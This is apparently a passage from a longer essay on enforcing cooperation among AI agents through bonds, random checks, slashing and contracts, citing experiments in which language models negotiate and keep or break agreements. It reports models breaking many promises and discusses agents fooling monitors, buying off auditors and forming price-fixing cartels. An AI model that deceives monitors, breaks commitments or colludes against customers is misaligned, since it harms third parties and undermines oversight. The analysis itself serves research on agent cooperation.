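The buyer recovers the full price, and the seller loses 20 overall. In the earlier version, the challenger was paid first and the rest went to an outsider, so a cheated buyer recovered nothing from the bond. Sharma still has the outsider paid in the last step, because a buyer who could collect more than it lost would have a reason to invent complaints.

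The fund is separate from the bond because some checks are expensive. If the only way to prove a fault is to redo the whole job, the proof costs about as much as the job, or roughly ten times a bond set at 10% of the job's cost.

### Why nobody may check

So far *q* has been a given number, but it depends on whether people or programs spend money on checking, and they may have little reason to. Game theorists study this as the inspection game. Suppose A decides each time whether to spend 0.3 on testing B's backup, and wins B's bond of 4 if the test exposes a false receipt. Assume A gains nothing else from the test.

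If B never cheated, A would save 0.3 by not testing, but if A never tested, B would always cheat. The only stable outcome is a mixture in which neither can do better by changing its behaviour. B cheats 7.5% of the time, so A wins 0.3 per test on average, exactly what a test costs. A tests half of the time, so B loses 2 on average when it cheats, exactly what it gains. A bond of 4 was enough to deter B at *q* = 0.5, but some cheating remains, because without it A would stop testing.

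With a bond of 20, B cheats 1.5% of the time and A tests 10% of the time. That improvement depends on A receiving the bond. If the contract instead destroys the bond and pays A a fixed reward of 1 for each false receipt, B cheats 30% of the time whatever the size of the bond, and a larger bond only makes A test less often.

In 2015 Luu and colleagues described a similar problem, the "verifier's dilemma", among the computers that maintain blockchains. These computers are supposed to check one another's transactions. But a long check takes time that a computer could use to compete for the next reward, and most transactions are valid.

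Inviting outsiders to check deliveries works no better when checks are expensive. Suppose a check costs 18, a tenth of the price in Sharma's example. Even with a bounty of 180, an outsider breaks even only if one delivery in ten is bad. Sharma concludes that when a check costs more than roughly 10% of the price, no bond that a seller would rationally post makes it worthwhile for outsiders to check. *PACT* therefore forbids contracts from relying on outside challengers alone.

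An outsider who finds a breach may earn more by keeping quiet than by reporting it. If the price of 180 is still in escrow and the bond is 18, exposure costs the seller 198, while the bounty can be at most 18. Any private payment between 18 and 198 leaves both the seller and the outsider better off than a report would. Raising the bounty to the seller's full loss would leave nothing for the buyer and reward false accusations.

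### Making sure that somebody looks

When a check costs a small fraction of 1% of the price, the parties can check everything. They can often choose a cheaper check. Redoing a large data conversion, for example, costs about as much as the original job, while running an agreed test on the result costs less than a hundredth as much. Sharma considers an adequate test that people run more valuable than a stronger one that nobody can afford. In another method, bisection, the two sides narrow their disagreement to a single step of the computation and check only that step.

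For checks that cost around 1% of the price, *PACT* proposes random checks that the buyer commits to in advance. The buyer picks a secret number and commits to it before the seller delivers. After delivery, that number and a code computed from the delivery determine whether the delivery is checked. The seller can't tell which deliveries are safe to fake, and the buyer can't influence which ones are checked. This solves the problem in the inspection game, where the buyer cuts back on checks when cheating becomes rare. Sampling still requires large bonds, since checking half of the deliveries requires a bond as large as the price.

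To make it more expensive for a seller to buy silence, *PACT* pays the full bounty to everyone who independently discovers the same breach. If five people discover it, the seller has to bribe all five. But the five bounties come out of one bond, so together they can't exceed what the seller stands to lose, and a seller who knows all five can still afford to outbid them. The rule probably helps mainly because the seller can't be sure who else has noticed. Sharma accepts that a determined seller can still buy off a single discoverer.

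Polinsky and Shavell warn that a bounty open to everyone can attract too much effort, as when too many boats fish the same waters. They see less need for outsiders to find violators in contract law, because the victim of a broken contract knows who broke it and can sue.

*PACT* uses this too, by letting the buyer challenge its own seller. A buyer who can recover 180 won't keep quiet for less, and a buyer who accepts 190 has in effect settled out of court. But then the seller's other customers never hear about the breach. The buyer also has to notice the breach, which is a problem for A with backups because A can't tell a false receipt from a true one until it tries to restore the file.

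### Forfeited deposits on Ethereum

Ethereum's public ledger shows which of its voting nodes, called validators, have forfeited deposits. A validator that signs two contradictory messages loses its place in the network and part of its deposit, a penalty known as slashing. One operator may run thousands of validators.

*Ethereum Proof-of-Stake Consensus Layer* (2023) counts 248 slashed validators from the start of the system to 15 May 2023. Of these, 230 had cast contradictory votes and 18 had proposed contradictory blocks, the batches of transactions that validators add to the ledger. MigaLabs' *Slashed Validators Discrepancies in popular Block Explorers* (2024) puts the total at 438 by September 2024. By June 2026, Rated's *Slashings* page listed a total of 573 in 151 incidents, with at most 77 in any one incident. Of the 573, 243 belonged to the largest operators, which have more than 5,000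 validators each, and 227 belonged to people who run their own validators.

Very few of these cases were attacks. Benjamin Edgington writes in eth2book's *Slashing* (2026) that, as far as anyone can tell, every slashing but one happened because an operator ran the same keys on two machines at once, perhaps hoping to stay online if one failed. The exception was a validator that attacked a relay, a service that passes blocks from their builders to validators.

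Individual incidents fit this account. On 10 September 2025, Ethereum slashed 39 validators belonging to Ankr. SSV Network's *Post-Mortem* (2025) reports that Ankr had mistakenly started a second copy of its validators during maintenance. SSV Network had an interest in clearing its software, which these validators used, but Ankr confirmed the mistake, and EthStaker's *Mass Slashing Event 10 Sep 2025* (2025) also blames operator error. Another firm, Staked, lost deposits on 75 validators after it changed its system to run faster. According to The Block's *Seventy-five Eth2 validators got slashed this week due to a bug*, Staked decided that the extra speed had not been worth the risk.

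Ethereum's deposits worked as designed, though early data suggested otherwise. He and Li (2022), in *Contract Enforcement and Decentralized Consensus*, used data from a popular website that displays the ledger and found that more than 75% of punishable acts had gone unpunished. They left open whether Ethereum or the website was at fault. *Don't Trust, Verify* traces all the apparent failures to punish to errors in how the website recorded unusual cases.

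Detection on Ethereum is also fast. Validators report 81% of offences within ten slots, or about two minutes. Two contradictory signatures prove guilt, and any computer can check them with little computation. Ethereum's code provides for a separate payment to whoever finds the evidence, but the validator that adds the evidence to the ledger could easily claim the discovery as its own. That validator therefore receives the whole reward, and the network relies on volunteers to search. Edgington considers this less than ideal but sufficient so far, since one honest searcher is enough.

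The small number of attacks is consistent with large deposits deterring them, but doesn't prove it, because potential attackers may have had other reasons to stay away. The record also provides little evidence about bonds for services such as storage, where a breach may leave no signature and one volunteer can't check every seller.

### Agents with little to lose

Nobody can forfeit more than they have, so if B owns only 1, *q* × bond cannot reach 2 at any detection probability *q*. Polinsky and Shavell make the same point about fines, which deter too little if an offender's wealth is smaller than the harm.

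B's operator could post the bond instead, as long as the operator loses it when B cheats. A and B could also divide the favour into smaller parts. If each of four parts costs B 0.5, and B completes one before it starts the next, a bond of 0.625 is enough at *q* = 0.8. For paid work, leaving more of the price in escrow has the same effect as a larger bond.

A wealthy agent can also make itself look poor by handing the work to a subcontractor it secretly controls, which has posted only a small bond. *PACT* blocks this by keeping the original seller liable for everything it owed the buyer, whatever happens further down the chain. The seller may recover money from its subcontractor, but the buyer doesn't have to wait for that.

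### Gains larger than any bond

The condition *q* × bond ≥ 2 applies only when B gains nothing from defecting beyond the saved cost of a favour. Suppose B holds A's only copy of a file worth 500 to A, and could demand 400 for its return. At *q* = 0.8, the bond would have to be 500. Locking up 500 for one round costs 50, and B earns only 0.5 for storing the file, so no sensible B would agree. A does better to keep copies with several agents, which reduces what any one of them could demand.

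Voting systems have the same limit on a larger scale. *STAKESURE* (2024) considers an attacker who bribes a third of the validators. Without slashing, validators are cheap to bribe because they risk little by taking part. Slashing takes their deposits if the attack fails, which raises the cost of corruption to roughly a third of all deposits. That is a lot of money on a large network, but an attacker who could gain more by rewriting the ledger would still find it worth paying.

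### Honest agents who lose their bonds

False alarms cost honest agents money and require larger bonds. If an honest B loses its bond with probability *r* in each round, refusing raises the risk only from *r* to *q*. The condition becomes (*q* − *r*) × bond ≥ 2.

With *q* = 0.8 and *r* = 0.1, the bond must be 2.86, and an honest B loses 0.29 per round on average. With *r* = 0.3, the bond must be 4 and the average loss is 1.2, more than the 1 that B earns from cooperating. In general, an honest B can expect to gain only if *r* is less than a third of *q*, even before the cost of locking up the bond. If A receives the forfeited bonds, the money stays between the two, but A profits from every false alarm.

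Some verification methods produce false alarms. If a seller uses a language model for a job, a verifier who repeats the work may get a different result even though nobody cheated. Sharma points out that a seller who did cheat can also use this variation as an excuse, so the contract has to state how much variation is acceptable.

A bond can also give others a reason to frame its owner. In the first version of *PACT*, the contract fixed the web address of the acceptance test but not its contents. After signing, a buyer could replace the test with one the seller was certain to fail, then keep the work and make the seller forfeit the bond. The current version includes a hash of the test in the signed contract, so both sides can tell if the test has been changed.

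Some networks reduce the harm from honest mistakes by making the penalty depend on how many validators offend together. Polkadot's *Offenses and Slashes* sets the forfeited share of the deposit at (3*x*/*n*)<sup>2</sup>, up to the whole deposit, where *x* of the *n* validators have offended. If there are 100 validators, a single offender loses 0.09% of its deposit, ten offenders lose 9% each, and 34 lose their whole deposits. The reasoning is that a single offender has most likely made a mistake, while a real attack needs many validators.

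This reasoning doesn't apply to the favour game, because B can do all the damage by itself. If A and B instead agreed on a small forfeit for the first missed favour and a large one for any repetition, B could still gain by refusing once and then leaving. With a first forfeit of only 0.5 and *q* = 0.8, B would expect to gain 1.6 this way.

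## How agents behave when they can make enforceable contracts

Every calculation so far assumes that A and B correctly judge their own interests. Actual agents may turn down a good contract, sign a bad one or misread one they have signed. Researchers have therefore let artificial agents propose contracts to each other in games where a computer enforces whatever they agree to.

### A payment for refusing

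Most of these contracts move payoffs from one agent to another depending on what each does. In the favour game, A and B might agree that whoever refuses pays the other 2.5. If both refuse, the two payments cancel.

| | B gives | B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **A gives** | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| **A refuses** | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |

A and B each now get 0.5 more by giving than by refusing, whatever the other does. Giving is better than refusing if the refuser must pay more than 2, and equally good if the payment is exactly 2. A bond has the same threshold when detection is certain, but the contract doesn't require anyone to lock up money in advance, provided that somebody can make the refuser pay.

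The contract takes effect only if both agents accept it. Weaker arrangements don't solve the problem. If the agents only talk beforehand, each still does better by refusing, whatever the other does. If only B binds itself to give, A still does better by refusing. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also cites Jackson and Wilkie's 2005 result that players in a Prisoner's Dilemma still fail to cooperate when each can commit to payments without the other's consent.

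Tewolde and colleagues prove a single theorem for contracts and three other mechanisms. Take a game with a Nash equilibrium, meaning an outcome from which no player gains by changing only its own strategy, and suppose that another outcome is better for everybody. Each mechanism then creates an equilibrium with the better payoffs. In the favour game, the four constructions work like this:

- *Repetition*: The same two agents keep meeting. Both give until somebody refuses, and then both refuse for ever. A refusal gains 2 once and costs 1 in every later round, so it doesn't pay if the chance of another round is always at least two thirds.
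- *Reputation*: Agents change partners every round. They all start in good standing, and an agent loses its standing by refusing a partner who has it. Agents give to partners in good standing and refuse the others. This also requires that another round be likely enough.
- *Mediation*: Each agent may let a mediator choose its move. The mediator gives on behalf of both agents if both delegate, and refuses on behalf of an agent that delegates alone. If B delegates, A gets 1 by delegating and at most 0 otherwise.
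- *Contract*: Both agents sign the agreement that whoever refuses pays the other.

The mediator needs control over the moves but doesn't need money. It does the same job as the matching programs in Tennenholtz's program equilibrium. Reputation requires the most information. To judge A for refusing to cooperate with C, B must know whether C was in good standing at the time, which depends on how C had treated its own partners.

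The theorem doesn't rule out the bad equilibrium. If B is going to reject every contract and refuse every favour, A gains nothing by signing a contract or doing a favour. We therefore can't predict from theory alone that agents will cooperate once they have contracts.

In 2010, Kalai and colleagues proved more generally that two players whose commitments can depend on each other's can reach every bargain that Tennenholtz's programs can, including very unequal ones. Players who can also commit to payments can reach still more outcomes. Suppose a job is worth 10 to B, and A gets 0 if it does the job and 1 if it doesn't. If B commits to pay 5 for the job, A gets 5 by doing it, more than any outcome of the original game would give it.

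### Sharing earnings

A contract can also have each agent hand over a fixed share of whatever it earns, instead of setting a price for each refusal. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) calculate the smallest share that resolves a dilemma. A dilemma is resolved when the moves that give the highest total payoff are also each player's best choice, whatever the others do.

Suppose A and B each keep a fraction *s* of their payoff and pass on the rest, losses included. When A gives, it bears 2*s* of the cost and receives 3(1 − *s*) of the benefit to B. Giving is at least as good as refusing if

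3(1 − *s*) ≥ 2*s*,

which holds for *s* up to 3/5. Each agent therefore has to hand over at least 40% of its payoff. In an example of Willis and colleagues, cooperating costs 1 and is worth 3 to the other player, so the players can keep up to 3/4. The more of their own payoff players can keep, the milder the dilemma.

The share an agent can keep also depends on who helps whom. Suppose A helps only B, B helps only C, and C helps only A. If each agent divides what it hands over equally between the other two, none can keep more than 3/7, but if each shares only with the agent that helps it, they can all keep 3/5.

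With this method, the agents agree on a few shares beforehand instead of listing a payment for every possible move. The monitor no longer has to recognise refusals, but somebody has to measure what each agent earned, which may be just as hard for a stored backup. The method also needs a currency that all the agents value equally.

### Agents that learn by trial and error

Earlier experiments used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. In *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022), one agent could propose a contract and any other agent could veto it. In one of the paper's games, Cleanup, agents earn reward by eating apples, which grow only if a nearby river is clean. Cleaning earns nothing, so selfish agents all look for apples instead. With a contract, one agent can pay another for each square of river it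 cleans.

They trained groups of two, four and eight agents, for 10 million steps in the more complex games. For comparison, they also trained agents without contracts, agents that could make each other gifts, and a single controller that moved all the agents at once. With a training method designed for contracts, the agents' total reward in Cleanup came close to the single controller's or exceeded it. (A single controller can in principle do anything the separate agents can, so if it fell behind, it had probably not finished learning.)

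Christoffersen and colleagues also prove that, with a rich enough choice of contracts, every equilibrium with credible threats gives the highest possible total reward, because the proposer can take the whole gain and so wants it to be as large as possible. In the favour game, B could combine the payment for refusing with a fee of 1 that A pays for signing. This removes the dilemma, but B gets 2 and A gets 0, as it would without a contract. If A turned this down, B could lower the fee slightly, and A would gain by signing. This reasoning assumes that an agent accepts any contract that leaves it better off.

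### Four mechanisms compared

Tewolde and colleagues tested their four mechanisms on the same language models in the same games, which they believe nobody had done before. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without step-by-step reasoning. They told every model to maximise its own points. Every possible line-up played three times, which produced more than 50,000 decisions.

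To choose a mediator or contract, each agent first proposed one, and then the agents voted for all the proposals they approved of. Agents could still decline to delegate to the winning mediator or to sign the winning contract.

One of the four games was a Prisoner's Dilemma. In the public goods game, three players choose whether to pay into a pot, which grows by half before they split it equally. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers set prices, and the one with the lower price gains at the other's expense. In the trust game, an investor decides whether to entrust more money to a partner, who then chooses whether to share the returns.

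The table shows average payoffs on a scale from 0%, where everybody defects, to 100%, where everybody cooperates. The last column shows the result of 1,000 steps of simulated selection, in which models that earn more become more common.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7% | 2% |
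| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32% | – |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 23% | – |
| Mediator | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80% | 100% |

Without a mechanism, all the models except GPT-4o defected almost every time. Contracts produced cooperation, but out of self-interest rather than kindness. The models explained their moves mostly in terms of their own payoffs and equilibrium play.

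Most of the lead that contracts have comes from the public goods game. They did no better than mediators in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and repetition did best in the trust game. Contracts also give weak players fewer chances to make mistakes. The group needs only one well-designed proposal, and once the agents have signed it, cooperating is clearly the best move. By contrast, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to a good mediator. GPT-4o sometimes identified the best move but then chose at random to "stay unpredictable".

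Selection removes most of these weak players, and repetition then works almost as well as contracts. So in these games, enforcement added very little for capable agents that expected to meet again, but it helped more when weak players were also present.

Contracts helped less than any other mechanism in an additional game, the stag hunt, where two hunters can catch a stag only together but either can catch a hare alone. Neither hunter gains by deserting a partner who hunts the stag, so each only has to trust the other to join in. Agents averaged 3.7 points out of 5 without a mechanism, 4.3 with contracts and at least 4.7 with each of the other mechanisms. A contract that changes the payoffs may be a distraction when the payoffs already give agents no reason to desert a cooperating partner.

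One party can also do badly even when the average is high. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have had if nobody had contributed. Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 that full cooperation yields. Claude's figure has a margin of 0.62, so its loss may not be typical, but Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes overly nice under contracts.

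In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde warns against reading the table as a general ranking of mechanisms, since each row tests a particular version. For example, the agents had no way to agree on what a bad record meant, and reputation might work better if they had one. The models also date from 2024 and 2025.

### Contracts in code and in plain language

People usually negotiate real contracts in conversation, and someone then has to work out what they agreed. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) studied this step with a board game in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*. Two players cross a small board of red and blue squares, and a player must give up a chip of a square's colour to enter it. One player starts with red chips and the other with blue, and each also has two green chips. A player who reaches the far corner scores 20 points, plus 5 for every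 chip left over, while a player who doesn't reach it scores nothing.

Of the 80 boards, 20 let both players cross alone, 20 let neither cross alone, and 40 let only one cross alone. In the main version of the game, players promise to pay for some of each other's later moves, but can break those promises when payment is due. In the other version, they exchange chips immediately.

The researchers added three kinds of contract. A *points* contract gives the partner part of a player's 20 points for finishing. The other two are *squares* contracts, which list the squares that each player will pay for on the other's behalf. If the squares contract is in code, a judge model turns the conversation into a list, both players confirm it, and the game then moves the chips automatically. If it is in plain language, the judge rereads the whole conversation at each turn and decides whether the agreement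 covers the move.

Six models, each instructed to be selfish, played against copies of themselves. Most played each board once per contract type. Joint reward is reported as a percentage of the highest possible total.

| Contract | Joint reward, with promises | Both players finish, with promises | Joint reward, with immediate exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 60% | 81% |
| Points, in code | 78% | 62% | 82% |
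| Squares, in code | 89% | 79% | 84% |
| Squares, in plain language | 75% | 57% | 73% |

The best contract added 12 percentage points when players depended on promises, but only 3 when they could exchange chips on the spot. An immediate exchange leaves no promise to break. The contracts didn't make players more honest. Players broke 32% of their promises without a contract and 29% with a squares contract in code. But they made 38% fewer promises under the squares contract, since it already covered many of the moves.

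Plain-language contracts appear to have failed because they discouraged further deals, rather than because the judge was bad. Wyse and colleagues found three mistakes among the 1,155 moves that the judge approved under these contracts, although that count leaves out moves it wrongly rejected. On boards where neither player can cross alone, the two players need a total of four chips from each other. Squares contracts covered about 2.6 squares whether they were written in code or plain language, so the players had to arrange the rest during the game. They proposed 3.0 further deals per game with a code contract and 1.4 with a plain-language one. Players who turned down further deals nearly always gave the existing contract as a reason. Both players finished in 79% of games with code contracts, 61% with no contract and 46% with plain-language contracts.

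Wyse and colleagues think the plain-language agreement influenced the players' reasoning too strongly. The comparison allows another explanation, because only the players with code had to check and confirm a precise list, and doing so may have shown them which squares were missing. Requiring both players to confirm a plain-language summary would test this, and might fix much of the problem.

They also paired different models on the boards where neither player can cross alone. Each cell gives the two players' average scores, in the order listed in the first column.

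| First and second mover | No contract | Squares contract in code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Haiku 4.5 | 69.5, 60.5 | 60.0, 60.0 |
| Haiku 4.5, GPT-4.1 | 63.0, 70.5 | 60.8, 59.0 |
| GPT-4.1, Qwen-3-30B | 0.0, 8.0 | 54.0, 47.2 |
| Qwen-3-30B, GPT-4.1 | 51.5, 3.2 | 65.2, 48.5 |

Without a contract, Qwen-3-30B kept only 6 of its 133 promises to GPT-4.1, and GPT-4.1 scored almost nothing. Adding a contract raised both players' scores. Haiku 4.5 kept all 81 of its promises. With this partner, the contract lowered the total score by about a tenth, and GPT-4.1 bore almost all of the loss. When an agent already has good reason to trust its partner, a contract may do more harm than good.

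The effect of bargaining power on the terms depended on the type of contract. On boards where only one player needed help, squares contracts written in code raised the weaker player's reward by 68% and did not significantly change the reward of the stronger player, who could have charged for its help but mostly didn't. Points contracts were much more lopsided and often gave points to only one of the two players. As the stronger player, GPT-4.1 secured a net 12.9 points when each side could see the other's position and 5.1 when the positions were hidden.

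### Perfect observation and certain payment

In all of these experiments, the program that runs the game also enforces the contract. It has access to every move and adjusts the payoffs. Christoffersen and colleagues state that their set-up has no concept of "breaking" a contract. In the board game, a player who can't deliver the chips it owes under a squares contract scores zero.

The results therefore measure how much agents gain from enforcement once they have it, not whether A and B could get enforcement of this quality. If A can prove only 70% of refusals, the payment of 2.5 is too small for the same reason that a bond of 2.5 would be, and A and B face the dilemma again. No player in these games could send a false receipt, so we also don't know whether a model that works out the best reply to a contract would also work out how to fool the monitor. If it could, selection might favour models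 that are good at deception over those that are good at cooperating.

Outside the laboratory, a mediator has its own interests. Sun and colleagues point out that a mediator who vouches for what agents are running can take a bribe to misreport it, and risks nothing if no single agent can prove the lie. Agents may also misreport their own situation to get better terms. Cryptographic proofs that a program ran as claimed would reduce this need for trust, but in 2023 they slowed even a small language model like GPT-2 by a factor of 10 to 20. Most deployed systems instead relied on monitoring and penalties, which Sun and colleagues consider too weak when a rare breach can bring an enormous gain.

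### Threats and cartels

Better enforcement would also make harmful commitments more dependable. Suppose A and B are negotiating how to split 2, and B puts 5 into a smart contract that destroys the money if B ever signs a deal leaving A with more than 0.1. A could normally ignore a demand for 1.9, because B would lose its own gain by walking away. But the deposit ensures that B will walk away from any deal that gives A more, so A does best to accept 0.1, although each could have had 1. If A has made the same commitment against B, no deal is possible and both get nothing.

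Sun and colleagues expect agents to compete to dictate terms, for instance by flooding the network so that other agents' commitments don't arrive. Being free to refuse a contract gives the other agents little protection, because the agent dictating terms has made sure that every alternative is worse.

Some contracts benefit everyone who signs them but harm somebody else. Suppose A and B both sell storage to C. Storing a file costs the seller 2 and is worth 3 to C. If A and B compete, the price falls to about 2 and C keeps nearly all of the gain. A and B would rather both charge 2.9 and split the work, which earns each an average of 0.45 per file. But A could then charge 2.8, get all the work and earn 0.8 per file, so an informal agreement is likely to collapse. If they instead sign a contract that makes whoever undercuts the other pay 0.5 per file, A would earn only 0.3 by undercutting, and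 the cartel holds. Since the contract records every price, the sellers also don't need price wars like those in Green and Porter's model.

Such a cartel counts as perfect cooperation if the measure includes only A and B. The traveller's dilemma describes two sellers who would both profit from keeping prices high, and the buyers are not players, so the 71% that contracts achieve in this game partly measures how well language models can fix prices. Tewolde and colleagues acknowledge the risk of collusion, and Tewolde says that future tests should check who benefits from cooperation and who is harmed by it.

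A platform could limit which contracts agents may make by enforcing only payments that depend on how the signatories treat each other. This would allow the payment for refusing a favour, and rule out B's deposit and the penalty for undercutting. But A and B can get around a rule about wording by agreeing to share all their earnings equally. A's income from undercutting at 2.8 is then 0.4, less than the 0.45 it gets from the cartel. That contract mentions neither prices nor C, and it would also solve the favour game. To tell a harmful contract from a useful one, the platform would have to look at the market in which the agents use it.

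The other reply is to give the people affected by a contract a say in it. Christoffersen and colleagues let any agent in the game veto a contract, and a platform could extend this right to outsiders such as C, who would veto the cartel. But C could also demand money for agreeing to a harmless contract, and among thousands of customers somebody probably would. Letting outsiders object, and having a judge decide whether the harm is real, avoids this problem but brings back the judge's errors. This could work on a platform whose operator knows the customers and can refuse to enforce a contract, but on an open ledger C would have nobody to object to.
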